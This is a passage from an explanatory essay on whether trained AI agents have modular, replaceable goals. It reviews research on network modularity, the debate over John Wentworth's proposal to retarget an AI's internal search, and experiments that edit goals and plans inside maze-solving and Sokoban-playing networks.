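Suppose six neurons form two groups of three, with every neuron connected to the other two in its group and a single connection joining the groups. Six of the seven connections lie inside groups, and half of all connections would be expected to do so by chance, so Q = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36. With two equal groups, Q cannot exceed 0.5. *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* reports that Q typically falls between about 0.3 and 0.7 for real networks with strong group structure, which usually have more than two groups.

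*Functional modularity* concerns what the parts of a network do. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) lists four properties of a functional module: it carries out part of a larger job, responds only to certain kinds of input, has limited access to information elsewhere in the network, and can break down without impairing other modules. The last property matters most to an engineer who wants to replace one part and keep the rest.

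A network can have structural modules without functional ones. In an earlier paper, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two subnetworks of 100 neurons, each of which saw an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if they differed. Each subnetwork could specialise in its own digit, because all it needed from the other was a single bit, odd or even. The researchers varied the fraction p of possible connections between the subnetworks, which determines Q:

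Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

They then measured specialisation in three ways, including how easily one could read each digit from each subnetwork. At Q = 0.35, with 18% of the possible connections present, a network could show little or no specialisation. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections were present.

Functional modules can also exist without structural ones. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out that two functions can share neurons but use different connections. The neurons then do little more than pass signals along, and a method that sorts neurons into groups will miss the modules. So a map of a network's wiring can't establish or refute P4.

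### Goals that change but share subproblems

In 2005, the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed an explanation for why natural evolution produces modules when simulated evolution mostly doesn't. They evolved logic circuits with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, each of which is either on or off. One goal was to compute

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is on. The computer kept a population of circuits, scored them by how often they gave the right answer, copied the better ones with random changes to their wiring, and repeated the process over many generations.

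When the goal stayed fixed, the circuits that evolved were tangled, and they were slow to adapt if the goal later changed. Kashtan and Alon then alternated between this goal and a second one:

(X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

Under these conditions, the circuits became modular. One part computed X XOR Y, another computed Z XOR W, and a third combined the results. The circuits also adapted quickly after each switch. The two goals require different answers for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, but a modular circuit can meet the new goal by changing only the part that combines the results.

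Kashtan and Alon called these *modularly varying goals*. A tangled circuit can be just as accurate as a modular one, so selection for accuracy on a fixed goal favors neither. After the goal switches, a modular circuit may need only one or two helpful mutations to recover, while a tangled one may need many, and the circuits that recover first leave the most copies. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations. They note that modularly varying goals can also make evolution much faster than a constant goal does.

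The result depends on the goals sharing subproblems. If the second goal had been (X AND Z) OR (Y AND W), a part that detects whether X and Y differ would have been of little use after the switch. Kashtan and Alon found that goals that varied at random did not produce modularity, and that modularity decreased once the goals stopped varying. A system trained on varied goals may therefore lose its modules if it is then trained for a long time on only one.

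Changing targets that share a part may not be enough to produce modules either. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks whose target alternated because hosts and parasites were evolving against each other. As expected, modularity did not increase when the whole target alternated, but it also did not increase when only half of the genes were involved in the contest. An earlier model with partly overlapping targets had produced modules, but it differed in several other ways, including how it represented genes and whether the targets came one after another or all at once. Changing goals therefore seems to have a real effect on modularity, but one that depends on the set-up.

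### The cost of connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, doubted that natural environments change in the right way often enough to explain how common modules are. They tested a cause that works even under a fixed goal, the resources that connections use. An animal has to grow its nerve fibres, maintain them and supply them with energy, so evolution should favour short, sparse wiring, which tends to form clusters.

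Their simulated networks received eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether there was an "object" (one of a set of patterns) on both sides. In one condition, selection favoured accuracy alone. In the other, it also favoured low connection costs, though the cost counted only a quarter of the time. The researchers compared 50 runs of each condition after 25,000 generations. They also took networks that had reached perfect accuracy and switched the task from "both sides" to "either side", or the reverse.

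| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Structural modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt, "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt, "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The networks with a connection cost were also more accurate, with a median of 100% compared with 98% for the others. Clune and colleagues note that the best possible tangled design is usually thought to beat the best possible modular one, but a good modular design may be easier to evolve because it has fewer connections to get right.

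They also ran the experiment with alternating goals. At its most effective, alternation produced about as much modularity as a connection cost did under a fixed goal, and the two together produced more than either alone. A connection cost increased modularity somewhat even on problems with no separable parts, such as deciding whether any four of the eight pixels were on. So finding modules in a network doesn't prove that its task breaks down into matching subtasks.

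These results are evidence against a strong reading of P4, in which a network that has only had one goal must be hard to redirect. Selection for less wiring gave the networks parts that were useful for a goal they had never faced, and cut the time they needed to adapt by around 95%. However, both questions were about the same objects on the same two sides, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the networks would learn to recognise different patterns or compare the brightness of the two sides.

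Whether modules develop may also depend on how the connections are changed. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found that mutations which add a random number to a connection's strength mostly don't lead to modularity, while mutations which multiply the strength do. Most AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adds a small positive or negative amount to every connection strength, or *weight*, to reduce the error. This is more like the first kind of mutation than the second, but the adjustments aren't random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

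### Clusters in trained networks

There is little evidence on whether modularly varying goals have the same effect under gradient descent. In one small, informal test, networks received two handwritten digits side by side. Some were trained to output the sum of the digits, and others a weighted sum whose weights changed every 10 passes through the data. If a network processes the two digits separately, replacing one of them should leave much of its internal activity unchanged. Replacing a digit changed the internal activity of the networks trained on changing sums about 20% less than that of the others. The effect is in the expected direction, but it comes from only about four runs of each kind and a rough measure of modularity.

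More is known about ordinary training. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, divided trained networks into 12 groups of neurons and scored each division by its *normalised cut*:

n-cut = Σ_i (weight of connections leaving group i) / (total weight of connections at neurons in group i)

A low score means the groups are fairly self-contained. Any network with uneven weights will contain some clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and checked whether the original network scored lower than the shuffled ones.

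Trained networks were usually more clusterable than untrained ones. Large image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Results for smaller image networks were mixed, and some were more clusterable than their shuffled versions only after training that randomly switched off neurons and then removed most of the weights.

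Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters come from separate computations. They trained networks on images made of two half-width pictures. In one task, both halves showed the same class of object and the network had to name it. In the other, the halves were independent and the network had to add their class numbers, so it would help to process each half separately. Networks trained on the second task were more clusterable than those trained on the first when measured relative to their own shuffled versions, but not in absolute terms.

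In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha (2024) found pretrained models "highly unclusterable". This doesn't necessarily conflict with findings that networks are more clusterable than shuffled copies of themselves, because such a network can still have far too many connections between its clusters for anyone to study or replace one by itself. For an engineer, the absolute amount of separation matters more than whether it exceeds chance. Researchers also disagree about what to measure, and *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* describes defining and quantifying modularity as an open problem.

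Designers can train for modularity directly. Golechha added a penalty for connections between clusters and got clusters that contained separate, smaller circuits for different classes of image. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), however, reports that enforcing clusterability reduced accuracy and did not give the modules meaningful roles. Its method makes groups of neurons compete for inputs. One training objective concentrates each input on a few groups, and another encourages different inputs to use different groups. The groups then specialised in particular classes of input, and accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network.

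Many large language models have a comparable design, called a mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the subnetworks. This reduces the computation needed, but *Sparse Competition* makes the general point that separating the parts of an architecture doesn't guarantee that they have meaningful functions.

### Specialisation and reuse

To find functional modules directly, Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a task, froze its weights, and searched for the smallest set of weights that could still do one part of the task. They call this set a *mask*. They wanted to know whether a network uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses the same weights when a function recurs.

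The networks mostly used separate weights for different operations, but they did not reuse weights when the same operation was needed twice. When a network had to either add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input, the two operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than near the input and output. But when a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, it learned addition separately for each pair. In one recurrent network (a network whose activity feeds back into itself), removing the weights needed for the first pair reduced accuracy on that pair from 100% to 2% but left accuracy on the second pair at 100%.

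An engineer who wanted to change how this network adds would have to find and change both copies. More generally, a skill learned in one context may not be available in another. Csordás and colleagues found that networks that translate simple text commands into actions also had separate weights for certain combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed all of them.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found much more reuse. They trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks in which the network receives a direction as input and must respond to it. In one task it must remember the direction and then point the same way, and in another it must point the opposite way. A separate "rule" input indicates which task to do. They then looked for *dynamical motifs*, recurring patterns of activity that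 carry out a particular computation.

One motif was a ring of stable states, one for each direction, which the network used in every task that required it to remember a direction. Networks almost ten times as large also shared motifs between tasks, although Driscoll and colleagues had suspected that the sharing was due to a shortage of neurons. After initial training, the networks could learn new tasks quickly by recombining their motifs.

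The two sets of results may be compatible. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. Their two additions used separate inputs and outputs, whereas all 15 of Driscoll and colleagues' tasks used the same ones. If this explanation is right, a network is likely to reuse a skill for a new goal that involves the same senses and actions, such as a new destination for a delivery robot.

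The motifs are another example of how function and structure can differ. They appeared in every network design that Driscoll and colleagues tried, but corresponded to distinct clusters of neurons only when the neurons' activity could not go below zero. In those networks, disabling one cluster impaired some abilities and left others intact. Networks of the other designs also reused motifs, but had no distinct cluster that an engineer could remove.

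Béna and Goodman's 2025 experiments suggest that specialisation depends on independently varying inputs and limited resources. When the two digits tended to be the same, specialisation disappeared, because either digit could be predicted from the other. When both subnetworks could see both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both by itself. Specialisation also changed from moment to moment as information passed between the subnetworks, so a part may be a module at one time and not at another.

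Networks trained on separable subtasks do not always develop separate modules. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes networks that had to keep two independent items in memory. With ordinary training, their neurons responded to mixtures of both items. The networks divided the items between their two halves only when training also penalised the halves for carrying the same information.

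Scarcity thus has two opposite effects in the argument from stored solutions. According to P1, it leads agents to store solutions for one goal, but penalties on connections and small subnetworks can also push a network towards parts that remain useful for other goals. A very large network with little penalty on connections is under less pressure to develop such parts, though the motifs in Driscoll and colleagues' larger networks show that it still may.

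### Subtasks and goals

Most modules in these experiments perform subtasks, such as reading a digit, computing X XOR Y or remembering a direction. A network could have excellent modules for subtasks without any part that represents its goal. For example, a delivery robot might have separate modules for reading room numbers, steering and opening doors, while a stored habit of going right controls all three. Retargeting the robot could still take little training, since an engineer could keep the modules and retrain only the habit.

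A network could also have a replaceable goal without having separate skills. Driscoll and colleagues' networks switch tasks as soon as the rule input changes, and would do so even if every neuron contributed to every task. Modular skills are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a goal to be separable in the structural sense. They matter mainly in the economic sense, because they reduce how much an agent has to relearn.

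In Kashtan and Alon's circuits, the part that combines the two XOR results is the closest thing to a goal module. An engineer can replace it and get a circuit that competently does something else. But it receives only two on/off signals, and there are only 16 ways to assign an output to each of their four combinations. The circuit has four inputs, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible goals, and all but 16 of them require changing the XOR modules too. Even the very simple goal of reporting whether X is on requires this, because whether X is on can't be determined from X XOR Y.

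Even this limited part developed because the subproblems stayed the same while the way of combining their results kept changing. When an agent trains on a single objective, the objective never varies independently of the skills that serve it, so training creates no comparable pressure to separate them. P4 is therefore plausible for a program trained only to win at chess. It is weaker for an agent whose goal changes during training, because that agent has to take in its current goal and act on it. Some trained networks do contain internal channels that track the current goal.

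## The proposal to redirect an AI's internal search

If a trained system contained a general planner and a separate part that set the planner's goal, an engineer could change that part and keep the system's skills. The alignment researcher John Wentworth based a proposal on this possibility in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), with the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". If he is right that capable AI systems will have this structure, then P4 is false of them, and C1, the claim that changing an agent's goal makes it less competent, may be false too.

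### Two assumptions and three steps

Wentworth assumes a version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, according to which different minds that learn about the same world end up with much the same concepts. In *The Plan* (2025), he illustrates it with a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion, and soon nobody can predict more about the gas than follows from its energy, volume and number of molecules. A human and an alien would therefore both have reason to think in terms of these quantities. Wentworth hopes that an AI will likewise have a concept of human values, or of some other suitable target, such as what its user intends.

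He also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the AI, one that can look for ways to achieve many different goals. Given both assumptions, engineers would use interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a network's internal activity represents. They would:

1. find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target
2. find the search process
3. rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept

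For the delivery robot, this would mean finding whatever represents "pharmacy" in its network, finding its planner, and connecting the two.

Alignment researchers often distinguish outer alignment (choosing the right objective) from inner alignment (getting a trained system to pursue it). Wentworth claimed that his proposal would completely eliminate the inner problem, because engineers would set the objective directly, but it leaves the outer problem open. He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected that engineers would have to write the target using the AI's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values".

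Redirecting the search was still part of Wentworth's plan at the end of 2025, though most of his research was on natural abstraction, which he considers the main bottleneck. One commenter on *The Plan* doubts that concepts such as love and humour would come naturally to an AI, because they may depend on having a human kind of mind. The interpretability tools needed for the plan are also uncertain. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that it has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. Even perfect tools would not help if the AI relied on learned heuristics and had no general search process to find.

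### How a search can use heuristics and stay general

Many readers took "search" to mean generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. Wentworth replied in a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, that a search process is general-purpose if it takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. It need not solve every possible problem or work by trial and error.

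A*, the route-finding algorithm, is a simple example. It builds up partial routes from the starting point and always extends the one that looks shortest overall. For a partial route that ends at point n, it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the route so far and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go.

Suppose the robot has to reach a room 6 metres east and 8 metres north of it. One corridor leads 6 metres east to a junction, and another leads 6 metres west to a second junction. The room is 8 metres from the eastern junction in a straight line, so f = 6 + 8 = 14 there. It is 14.4 metres from the western junction, so f = 6 + 14.4 = 20.4 there. A* explores the eastern corridor first, and tries the western one only if every route onward from the eastern junction has an f above 20.4.

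The straight-line estimate comes from a general method called *relaxation*:

1. Start with a problem that has many constraints.
2. Ignore some of them.
3. Solve the easier problem that remains.
4. Use its solution to guide the search on the full problem.

Here the ignored constraints are the walls. Without walls, the shortest route is a straight line. Walls can only make a route longer, so the straight-line estimate is never too high, which guarantees that A* finds the shortest route.

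Suppose the destination changes to a room 6 metres west and 8 metres north. The two estimates swap, and A* starts with the western corridor. Every stored estimate for the old destination would be wrong, but the rule for producing estimates works for any pair of endpoints without new training.

Wentworth argues that this is typical, and that heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. A busy person planning a trip to the shops should first look for a free slot in the calendar, because limited time rules out most plans. The same heuristic is useful for planning a workout or a meeting. It would be less useful to someone with the same goals but plenty of free time. *Searching for Search*, a post from later in 2022, gives the example of a long journey, which will probably involve booking a flight and getting to the airport whatever the destination.

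These examples show that reusable heuristics exist, but not that they are strong enough. In a building full of dead ends, straight-line distance is a poor guide. A table of true walking distances to the laboratory would lead A* directly along the shortest route, though it would be useless for reaching the pharmacy. An agent that only goes to the laboratory and needs to save computation has a reason to store the table.

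### Why training might produce a general search

Wentworth gives two main reasons to expect such a process in trained systems. One is that search is recursive. One way to find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle is to find a route to Sacramento and then continue from there. Each leg is also a route-finding problem, so a procedure that accepts different endpoints can solve each one. A network that had to solve many subproblems could therefore save space by learning one procedure and reusing it.

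The other reason is that training tends to favour compact solutions. When a policy needs fewer parameters, the remaining ones can take many values without changing the policy, so training is more likely to find it. A network that faces a wide variety of problems would then do better with a few general parts than with many specialised ones. Wentworth takes this argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper about trained networks that run searches of their own.

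A commenter on Wentworth's post disputed the compactness argument, saying that standard training favours small weights, which is different from favouring short programs. He added that if large language models had many spare parameters, developers should be able to compress them by a factor of 10 to 100, but they had managed only a factor of about two before performance fell sharply. Another commenter replied that a network could have a great deal of freedom in its parameters even if developers could not remove individual ones. Both were discussing models from 2022 or earlier, and neither argument is conclusive.

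### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that the proposal was a useful baseline but expected its assumption about search to be false. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he called the assumption a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by fairly weak arguments. He also preferred methods that still help when interpretability tools are poor. For example, in a debate between two AI systems, one could point out that the other seemed to be thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody could locate its search process.

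His main objection was that a model that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare 10 plans, or even a million, but then most of the selection happens when the model decides which plans to propose, and changing how it chooses among them may have little effect.

Even if an engineer changes the system's goal correctly, the system still chooses from plans that it learned to propose for the old goal. Suppose one in a million of those plans would serve the new goal. The chance that at least one does is 1 in 100,000 if the system considers 10 plans, and still only 63% if it considers a million.

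Wentworth answered that Shah seemed to be picturing brute-force search, and that A* needs less computation because it uses heuristics. Shah replied that an engineer would then have to change the heuristic along with the goal. He thought A* heuristics were already very specific to their setting and goal, and would have to be even more specific in a system far more powerful than today's. Wentworth responded by pointing to relaxation, which generates new heuristics automatically.

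Wentworth and Shah were probably thinking of different heuristics. Straight-line distance fits Wentworth's description, while the table of walking distances to the laboratory fits Shah's. Wentworth has shown that an efficient search can be general. Shah argues that training selects for efficiency, and that a heuristic made for one goal is often more efficient than a general one.

### The outermost call

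Shah then described two designs that Wentworth might have in mind. In one, the whole AI is an A* search with a single built-in goal. He saw no reason for such a search to stay general, since training would fill it with heuristics specific to that goal. In the other, A* is a subroutine. The AI generates useful subgoals, passes each to the subroutine, and carries out the plans it returns.

Wentworth had something like the subroutine in mind, although he expected the search to produce many of the subgoals itself. Shah asked what engineers would do with the part of the AI that decides what to search for. If they could replace it with a fixed concept such as "human values" without making the AI much less capable, Shah asked why training wouldn't already have replaced it with a fixed concept of reward.

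Wentworth replied that engineers need to change only the "outermost call". Suppose a robot's planner receives the goal "deliver this parcel to the laboratory". It might then call itself recursively, first with the subgoal "reach the lift" and then with "get the lift doors open". An engineer who wanted the parcel to go to the pharmacy would change the original request and let the planner set its own subgoals. Shah, who had not been thinking about recursion when he first objected, accepted that a trained system could be built like this and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail in such a system. But he still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training, with search playing a smaller role.

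The reply has a gap, because recursion is a reason only for the *inner* calls to be general. The top-level goal might not be a call at all. A robot that has only delivered to the laboratory could have a fixed habit of calling a general route-finder to get to the lift and then to the laboratory. No part of it would contain the instruction "deliver to the laboratory". An engineer could bypass the habit and give the route-finder a new destination, but couldn't give it a goal other than reaching a place, such as keeping the corridor clear.

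Wentworth's evidence from people has the same limitation. He describes a colleague whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party. The colleague did most of these things only once, and did them decently, which is good evidence that people can plan for unfamiliar goals. However, he presumably took on each task for reasons of his own that didn't have to change, such as wanting to do his job well. The example therefore shows that people can accept new subgoals, which is easier than replacing their final goals. Wentworth also concedes that most people mostly "operate out of cache", meaning they reuse stored solutions, as P1 would predict.

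### A chess engine that counts pawns

Another commenter, Mark Xu, gave a more concrete objection. He imagined retargeting Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. This goal is trivial if taken literally, because each player starts with eight pawns and can never gain another. The example works better if the goal is to end the game with as many pawns as possible.

Stockfish's search procedure survives the change, because it can work with a different score. (It would still assume that the opponent wants the opposite of what it wants, which is no longer true if the opponent is playing to win.)

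The evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is for winning, cannot be reused for the new goal. If White opens by moving two particular pawns, Black can give checkmate on its second move. The evaluation function would score positions that lead to this checkmate very low, since it is the worst possible result under the old goal. But it is a perfect result under the new goal, because the game ends with all eight of White's pawns on the board.

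The endgame tables wouldn't work with the new score either, so an engineer would have to recompute them. These tables list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. When White has a king and a pawn against a lone king, the table often shows a win, which White achieves by moving the pawn to the far end of the board and exchanging it for a queen. But that exchange would give up White's only pawn.

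In the meantime, Stockfish could use the number of pawns currently on the board as a rough evaluation and look a few moves ahead to protect them. The methods for building evaluation functions and tables also still work. The goal is separable in the structural sense introduced earlier, but replacing it takes a lot of work. Xu expects that finding good heuristics for pawns would take an entirely separate learning process. He notes that even the claim that equally good heuristics exist requires something like the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly the idea that a strategy useful for one goal has an equally useful counterpart for another.

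Xu thinks that specialised heuristics multiply an agent's speed instead of adding a little to it, so general algorithms can't compete. His example is sorting. Sorting 10 cards by random shuffling takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort, a standard algorithm, needs about 25 comparisons. But quicksort can put the cards in any order, such as by suit or by value, given a rule for comparing two cards. Because it is specialised for one kind of task but general across goals within it, it fits Wentworth's account at least as well as Xu's, and the endgame tables are a better example for Xu.

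Wentworth largely accepted that specialised systems would have specialised heuristics, but replied that such systems would not be generally intelligent and that most of the catastrophic risk comes from systems that are. Xu answered that general agents are also much better at some things than others. People can pursue almost any goal, but they are far better at seeking status than at making large cubes of iron. Xu expected an AI redirected towards human values to be at a similar disadvantage against AIs that kept the goals they had practised.

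Another participant thought this mattered only if competition was fierce. He argued that if engineers could redirect all the relevant systems, those systems would serve human values inefficiently but well enough. Xu thought even moderate competition would matter, because he imagined a gap as large as the one between modern deep learning and earlier methods. Neither had measurements of the gap's likely size.

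### What kind of training would favour each outcome

Shah's prediction is most plausible when a system has a single goal, faces many similar situations and can do little computation for each decision, because these conditions favour stored solutions. Wentworth's prediction is most plausible when a system trains on many goals in a shared environment and has time to deliberate. His compactness argument explicitly assumes a wide variety of problems.

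Training on a single goal might still produce a general search procedure if the task is long enough. *Searching for Search* argues that a system with one target benefits from a search procedure it can retarget if it has to break its task into subproblems with their own targets. Such a procedure is more useful to a robot crossing a hospital with lifts, ramps and locked doors than to one moving along a corridor of five rooms.

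Most language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each word or part of a word. As *Searching for Search* points out, a layer can't pass information back to itself, so a transformer that needed the same subroutine several times in one pass would have to learn a separate copy for each use. This weakens the argument from recursion, which relies on one procedure that a system can call again. Reasoning models partly avoid the limit, because each word they write becomes an input to the next pass. Commenters on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a post from March 2026, disagree about how much this helps. One argues that a single word carries only about 10 bits of information, too little to support a deep search. Others reply that the model can also use its internal states from earlier words, which carry far more information.

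A general search process might also be hard to learn by gradient descent, which works in small steps. A commenter on *The Plan* suggests, without having worked it out formally, that if 1,000 parts are useless until all of them are in place, learning them would take time exponential in 1,000, which in practice means never. If each group of 50 parts helps a little by itself, the time is exponential only in 50. If he is right, a general search will probably develop only where its pieces, such as estimating distances or choosing subgoals, are useful before the whole exists. This is more likely when tasks are varied and have many subproblems.

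*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) states an extreme version of the opposing view, that a language model succeeds at a task only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. Its test case is "chmess", chess with slightly altered rules. If the theory were true, language models would have little general search to redirect. The theory is hard to evaluate without a measure of similarity, because their training data is broad enough to contain something similar to most of what users ask for.

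The timing of the intervention could matter as much as the type of training. Wentworth suggested redirecting the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, so that a misaligned AI doesn't develop first. This could also reduce the problem that Shah and Xu describe, because an agent that received its new target early would learn most of its heuristics while pursuing it. But if training still rewarded the old goal, it would tend to undo the change or favour heuristics that served the old goal. Engineers would have to change the reward as well, and they would then be retraining the system for the new goal. Redirecting a finished system avoids this conflict, but the system has already learned its heuristics under the old goal, so researchers who edit goals inside trained networks are testing the harder case.

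## Goals located and edited inside trained networks

An engineer can replace the factored robot's goal because they know which register holds it. In a trained network, they would have to find the goal first, and according to P4 there may be no replaceable part. Researchers have looked for one in several trained networks, mostly in agents that play simple games.

This kind of research can produce three results that are easy to confuse. A goal is *decodable* if someone can read it from the network's internal activity. It is *causally used* if editing that activity changes the agent's behaviour as expected. It is *replaceable* if an edit makes the agent pursue a different goal about as skilfully as it pursued the old one. Only a replaceable goal would be strong evidence against P4, and Wentworth's proposal also needs goals to be replaceable.

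Researchers can sometimes decode a goal from a network's activity even if the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. They usually decode with a *probe*, a small model like the classifier that Guo and colleagues trained on their household agent's activity. If a delivery robot has a camera, a probe might find the laboratory's location in its network just because the laboratory door is in the picture, even if the robot always turns right. An agent may also use a goal that researchers can't replace with another. Scrambling the activity that represents the laboratory might make the robot wander, but this wouldn't show that editing the activity could send it to the pharmacy.

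### The maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest case of a partly replaceable goal. It studies a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. The network's input is a small colour image of the maze, and its only reward was 10 for reaching the cheese. It trained on 100,000 mazes, all with the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right.

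When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split, and the agent reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three distances predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even when the number of steps was the same, although it doesn't affect how soon the agent can reach the cheese. The agent therefore seems to have at least two tendencies, and their relative strength depends on the maze.

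About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the network used them, they replaced the activity of these channels with their activity from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, by carrying the location of the cheese.

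They then tried to redirect the agent without retraining it, by changing a single number. They picked a square in the maze, found the matching point in one of the 11 channels, and set its activity to 5.5. The agent often went to that square and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked in different places, they removed the cheese and tried to send the agent to every square. For each square, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path. For example, a path of three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 would score the cube root of 0.27, or about 0.65. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

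These scores are not success rates, since an agent that scores 0.647 on a path of 10 moves has only a 1.3% chance of making all 10 correctly. It could still arrive after a wrong turn, though. The edit raised the scores everywhere, but the agent was harder to send to squares far from its usual route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also represent the location of the cheese somewhere outside the 11 channels.

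Whether the edit changed the agent's goal is debatable. Mini and colleagues also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent keener on cheese. This suggests that the channels represent where the cheese is, and that the edit works by giving the agent a false belief. Similarly, if someone moved the "Laboratory" sign to the pharmacy door, the robot would go to the pharmacy while still trying to reach the laboratory.

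This may be good enough for an engineer who only wants to send the agent somewhere else. But it is not obvious how a grid of locations could represent a different kind of goal, such as visiting every corridor or staying out of dead ends.

The agent's attraction to the top-right corner also remained. Mini and colleagues found a second vector. Adding it made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. When they copied in activity from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway. An engineer would have to find and disable this tendency separately.

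### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several researchers have studied agents that learned the game without a built-in planner or world model. These agents use a network that does several rounds of computation before each move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move, and the paths seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

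Bush and colleagues then edited these plans. They designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one of the boxes. In each level, they changed the network's activity to represent that the agent would never use the short route and would set off along the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer edited, 90% to 99% of edits succeeded for walking and 56% to 81% for pushing. Similar edits that changed the activity in random directions succeeded about 30% of the time for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing.

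The plan can therefore be decoded and causally affects what the agent does, and the agent can skilfully carry out an edited plan. But the agent still pushed every box onto a target. The edit was like closing a corridor in the hospital, which changes the delivery robot's route but not its destination.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues came closer to testing the destination. They trained probes on a similar agent, including one to predict which target the agent would fill next, and measured how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour to match the edit. The F1 score in the table measures how accurate a probe's predictions are, out of 100. In the last column, an edit counts as successful if any of the possible alternatives worked.

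| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next target was partly decodable, but editing it had hardly any effect. The agent may choose each box's route first, in which case the next target would follow from those routes. Even a successful edit would only have changed the order in which the agent filled the targets or which box went where. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a bad plan on the agent and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better one and followed it, so whatever makes the agent solve the puzzle was still there.

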